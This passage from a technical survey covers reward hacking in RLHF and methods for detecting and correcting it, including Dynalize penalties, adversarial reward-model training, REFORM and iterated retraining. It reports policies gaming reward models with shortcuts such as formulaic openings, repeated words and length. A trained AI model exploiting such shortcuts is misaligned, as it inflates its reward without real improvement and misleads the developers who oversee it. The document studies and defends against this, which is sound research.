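Another experiment in the survey shows how much harm this can do when a method changes the training data rather than the reward. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, and a judge preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one only 44% of the time. Balancing by length is cruder than using a weak model's confidence, but both methods change which pairs influence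 training.

When a correction targets several features, Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring all of them in the policy's responses, along with plausible features that the correction did not target. The policy may still exploit the targeted features even if the correction removes them all on the audit distribution, and removing correlated features together may also remove useful information. A good result supports only the claim that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

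The main attraction of a weak model is that developers can train against it without naming any shortcut, but they still need a list of features to check whether the policy has moved to another shortcut. They don't need the list if they only want to know whether quality improved, because people can compare the two policies' responses directly. But those people can miss problems such as errors hidden by a confident tone.

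The same comparisons could help choose how much of the weak model's margin to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues suggest diagnosing overcorrection by varying the correction's strength between zero and one. If some intermediate strength produces a better policy than no correction, the full correction went too far. If none does, the correction removed something informative, and reducing its strength will not help. When the correction comes from a weak model, the annealing exponent $\alpha$ could set its strength. Each value of $\alpha$ would require training a new reward model and policy, then judging that policy's responses, which may contain shortcuts that the original pairs did not.

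## Updating the debiasing from the policy's own responses

The corrections described so far are complete before policy training begins, so they cannot respond to shortcuts that the policy finds later. An Atari experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows the danger. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward predicted by the model kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

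Developers can instead keep searching for shortcuts while the policy trains. Optimization can make a rare habit common, which makes it easier to find in the policy's own responses. But nobody has labeled these responses, so developers need another way to decide which habits are harmful.

### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this search. The method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score.

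Every five training steps, a large language model (the proposer) reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward scores and a label for each response that scored above the average for its prompt, because training makes those responses more likely. The proposer looks for flaws that recur in the high-scoring responses and describes them in a sentence or two. A new penalty needs examples from at least two prompts and must not duplicate an existing one, and each round adds at most one. A smaller language model, the judge, then checks every response against all active penalties. With $\mathcal{B}_t$ for the list of penalties at step $t$, the reward becomes

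$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds behavior $j$ in the response and 0 otherwise. A behavior that the reward model values at more than half a point therefore still pays off, though less than before. When no sampled response triggers a penalty any longer, the method drops it from the list. The proposer works in the background, so policy training does not have to wait for it.

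Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counseling, the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the outside test was MindEval, which rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories, and the outside test was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100. "Late" in the table is the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

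| Task and reward | Reward model score, late | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Much of Dynalize's late advantage comes from avoiding that fall. Stopping ordinary counseling training at its best checkpoint would have given 3.69 instead of 3.39, closing two thirds of the gap to Dynalize's 3.84. But developers need a benchmark they trust to know when to stop, and Dynalize also reached a higher peak.

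About half of the late gain in counseling comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. Its score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the other four rose by 0.19 to 0.35. It is also the criterion closest to what the penalties target. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but the gains were at least as large with two other judges. All the judges were language models, and the comparison used only one run per method and task.

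Without penalties, some habits spread to most of the policy's responses. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covering that opening took effect. In creative writing, nearly all of the final stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

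Preference pairs are poorly suited to exposing a habit like opening replies with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues point out that one such reply is harmless, and the problem is that most replies open this way. An annotator comparing two single replies has no reason to reject the opening, so a weak model could not learn to detect the problem even from perfect labels. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations with up to four of the policy's replies, so that the reward model's input would include earlier repetitions. Without penalties, MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

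Other systems also revise the reward during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains research assistants with scoring criteria that change as the policy changes. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules for newly detected reward hacks. In *EvoRS* (2026), a language model reads the policy's responses and repairs the reward. It found high-scoring stories with leftover word-count tags and placeholders, and added a penalty. In a role-playing task, it found a group of clearly different responses whose scores differed by only about 0.01. Penalties alone would not have fixed this, and the model added an aspect of quality that was missing from the reward.

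### Retraining the reward model on what the policy found

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from responses the policy wrote during counseling training. In each pair, the chosen response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter for reward, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original ones. Its test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old model.

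When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the reward model's score kept rising while the MindEval score rose and then fell, as before. Test accuracy, which had barely changed, had not indicated whether this would happen. Dynalize wrote 15 penalties for the new reward model, which they describe as mostly different from the 20 for the old one. But the full descriptions suggest considerable overlap. Both lists penalize asking several questions at once, restating the user's words before a question and explaining the clinical rationale at length. So retraining failed to remove some known shortcuts, and others appeared. One new penalty targets replies as short as "Night." These may be an overcorrection, since many of the old penalties targeted wordiness.

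This result is discouraging for debiasing done only once, before policy training. The reward model was retrained on thousands of examples of what a policy had actually exploited, and the next policy still found ways to raise its score without improving. A weak model trained on the original pairs has less information about what a policy will exploit. But the experiment covers one task and one round of retraining, and no person labeled the new pairs. The old reward model already scored the chosen responses in those pairs highly, so the pairs could pass on any bad preference that the proposer had missed.

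Bukharin, Qian and colleagues had more success with repeated retraining in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They trained a separate policy to attack the reward model by writing responses that this model scored high and a second reward model scored low. Leading reward models turned out to give high scores to responses without punctuation or with random text in the middle. In each round, they added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as rejected answers. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and policies could train for three times as many steps before showing reward hacking. But the attack cannot find a shortcut that both reward models share, because it depends on their disagreement.

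Labeling the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them also reduces overoptimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling responses, retraining the reward model, and training the policy again. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and the models under study were much smaller. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains leveled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable approach, because policies that had overoptimized were hard to recover.

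### Adding counterexamples to easy pairs

Down-weighting treats easy pairs as a source of shortcuts. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead use them to make new training data. Their method, REFORM, selects the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model gets right most confidently. A weak model would probably find many of them easy too.

REFORM then writes a new version of each response, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To replace the chosen response, it takes likely next tokens from a policy trained on the preference data and picks those that lower the reward while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good answer that the reward model underrates. To replace the rejected response, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward, which should produce a bad answer that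 the reward model overrates. If the reward model ranks a new version wrongly against the other response in the pair, REFORM adds the two to the training data with the correct label.

Adding counterexamples differs from down-weighting because it supplies evidence against the shortcut. Suppose a phrase occurs in the chosen response of 1,000 pairs and never in a rejected one. Cutting the weight of these pairs to a tenth leaves the equivalent of 100 pairs in favor of the phrase and none against it, so the phrase still predicts the chosen response perfectly. Adding 100 pairs in which the phrase occurs only in the rejected response lowers the log-odds that a response with the phrase is the chosen one to $\ln(1000/100) \approx 2.3$, and adding 1,000 lowers them to zero. The original pairs also keep their full weight, so the reward model can still learn from them what makes an answer good.

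Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, where it enlarged the training data by 10%. On average, the new reward models were more robust to padded, repeated and misspelled text, but slightly less robust to capitalized harmful words. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. A language model judge also rated responses from policies trained with the new reward models as less harmful.

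The method depends on the generated answers being as good or as bad as intended. If the supposedly underrated version of a good answer really is worse, the new pair teaches the reward model an error. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new pairs, and they acknowledge that the search cannot find every failure. REFORM also finishes before policy training begins, so it too would miss failures that first appear during that training.

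### Inferring difficult groups during policy training

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, made an early attempt to find difficult examples during policy training without labels. They use PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. They add a classifier to the critic that sorts responses into two groups and train it to make the groups' average returns, $R_1$ and $R_2$, as different as possible. The policy then maximizes

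$$\text{average return} - \lambda\,\frac{(R_1-R_2)^2}{4},$$

where the fraction is the variance of the two averages and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier and the policy take turns, so the groups change as the policy does. Zheng and colleagues also apply a stronger KL penalty to responses that probably belong to the high-return group, which limits how far the policy can pursue easy rewards.

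In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, human judges preferred this method to PPO with an ordinary KL penalty on all three kinds of prompt. On prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, it won 38.7% of comparisons and lost 25.8%, with the rest tied. Most of this advantage comes from the grouping. When GPT-4 was the judge, removing the grouping reduced the lead on those prompts from 14.5 percentage points to 1.

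Like a weak model, the classifier doesn't need anyone to say what distinguishes the groups. But it sorts responses by the reward they earn, and a low reward may be correct. If one group earns high returns because of a shortcut, the policy could close the gap by using the same shortcut in the other group. The stronger KL penalty works against this, but Zheng and colleagues did not track any particular shortcut, and they kept the reward model fixed throughout.

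### An untested design for refitting a weak model

No one appears to have refitted a weak reward model on a policy's responses during training. Some evidence supports the idea. For example, Liu and colleagues found that weights fixed before training did worse than no reweighting. Refitting would involve pausing policy training at intervals, collecting labels for new pairs, and updating a small model that corrects the reward.

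Some pairs should compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. If a share $p$ of the current policy's responses to a prompt has some feature, two random responses from it differ in that feature with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 48% when $p$ is 0.6, but only 4% when $p$ is 0.98. Once nearly every story contains "galactic", the word's effect cancels out in nearly every pair of the policy's own stories. The reference model rarely uses the word, so almost every pair with one story from each model would differ in it. Developers could also add pairs on which two reward models disagree, but how much this helps depends on the responses. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) and a strong negative correlation on responses from their attack policy (−0.70).

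The new pairs need fresh preference labels. Without them, the small model could only imitate the existing reward model's choices, so it would learn which simple features the reward model favors but not whether people favor them too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that self-generated rewards often fail and that human preference data remain necessary. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) offers a partial counterexample. It adapts a reward model trained on older preference data to the policy's latest responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on the true reward. Such adaptation can help when old preferences carry over to new responses, but the old labels do not show whether people would mind a habit that was absent from the old responses.

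Refitting the weak model on the new labels and subtracting it again can strengthen a shortcut or leave it unpenalized. Suppose the original pairs slightly favored stories about space, with log-odds of 0.2. The policy then writes about space all the time, and when people compare its stories with the reference model's, they choose the story without space 80% of the time. The log-odds are now −1.39, and the refitted weak model learns this. If developers subtract its margin while retraining the main model on the original pairs, the main model learns $0.2+1.39=1.59$ and favors space more strongly than before. If they retrain on the new pairs, it learns $-1.39+1.39=0$ and does not penalize the overuse of space that people just rejected.

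Reversing the roles avoids both errors. Developers would freeze the main reward model, add a small model's score to it, and train only the small model on the new pairs. With $m$ for the main model's margin on a pair and $c$ for the small model's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m+c).$$

The small model then learns the difference between people's preferences and the reward model's. In the example, its margin for a story about space is $-1.39-0.2=-1.59$, which brings the total to −1.39. Unlike in ordinary product of experts, developers keep the small model and use the combined score to train the policy.

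This would also avoid subtracting quality along with length. In the earlier linear example, the reward model has learned $a+b\ell$, while the new labels would depend only on $a$. The small model would therefore learn $-b\ell$, whatever the correlation between length and quality, and the combined score would be exactly $a$. This works only if the new annotators do not share the bias.

### Monitoring the refit and how it could fail

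Labeling takes time, so developers could look for warning signs between rounds by tracking how the original weak model scores the policy's responses. A rising score would mean that the policy is moving toward simple features that predicted the original labels, but those features may also increase when responses really improve. In the linear example, a policy optimized only for quality gains $1/\beta$ in quality and $0.4/\beta$ in length. The weak model scores length at 0.4 per unit, so its score for the policy rises by $0.16/\beta$ even though the reward contains no shortcut.

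A flat score would not be reassuring either, because the weak model has not learned to detect a habit that was missing from its training pairs. The clearest warning would be a reward that keeps rising while the latest policy stops winning new human comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly notes that overoptimization is hard to detect without labeled data from the region that the policy is exploring. It adds that collecting labels too often wastes them, while waiting too long lets the policy reach responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

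The refit could fail even with good timing. Annotators who see one pair at a time would still miss the repeated "Okay", so some of them would have to read batches of the policy's responses. The small model may not be able to represent a complicated shortcut. The policy would also amplify sampling errors. If 600 of 1,000 new pairs differ in a feature that people hardly care about, the error in the feature's log-odds is about 0.08, which at $\beta=0.05$ changes the policy's odds of using the feature by a factor of about five.

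Old shortcuts can also come back. In Dynalize's creative writing run, the penalty for excessive length joined the list at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45. Developers should therefore keep the labels from earlier rounds, as Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest, and may have to restart the policy if it already relies too heavily on a shortcut. Each correction can also push the policy toward a different shortcut. Even with Lamparth and colleagues' sufficiency theorem, developers can detect this only in features they thought to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking.

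Human labels would be the main cost. A thousand comparisons per round is a modest expense for general chat, but a large one if every annotator has to be a clinical psychologist. Dynalize needs no new labels, but its judge must read every training response, which comes to about 100,000 over 200 steps.

### What a language model can miss

Dynalize can penalize only what its proposer recognizes as a flaw. The proposer's instructions name typical patterns, such as inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openings, and many of the penalties are of this kind. The sample is also small, at 16 prompts per round. A habit that appears in 2% of responses, independently of the prompt, has about a 13% chance of turning up for at least two of those prompts. For a habit that appears in 10% of responses, the chance is 84%. The proposer is therefore likely to overlook a habit until it has begun to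 spread, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent hacking before it shows in the responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model during training, which might in principle reveal changes earlier.

A proposer can also be wrong about what the reward model favors. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by adding the supposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits changed the score as predicted for only 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations. A model trained on the outcomes of these tests did better but stayed below 50%. Dynalize has no such test, so some of its penalties may target behaviors that only happened to occur in high-scoring responses.

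Asking the proposer to check its own ideas may not be enough. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to work out a hidden rule by proposing sequences of three numbers. The models often chose sequences that fit their current guess instead of ones that could refute it. Instructions to counter this raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%.

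A small model fitted to people's choices could pick up a dislike that nobody has put into words, as long as the pattern is simple, because it does not need to recognize or describe the flaw. A language model can find more complicated flaws. In creative writing, for example, one of the penalties was for a villain who changes sides after one short speech. Both would miss a confident factual error that neither the annotators nor the language model can spot.
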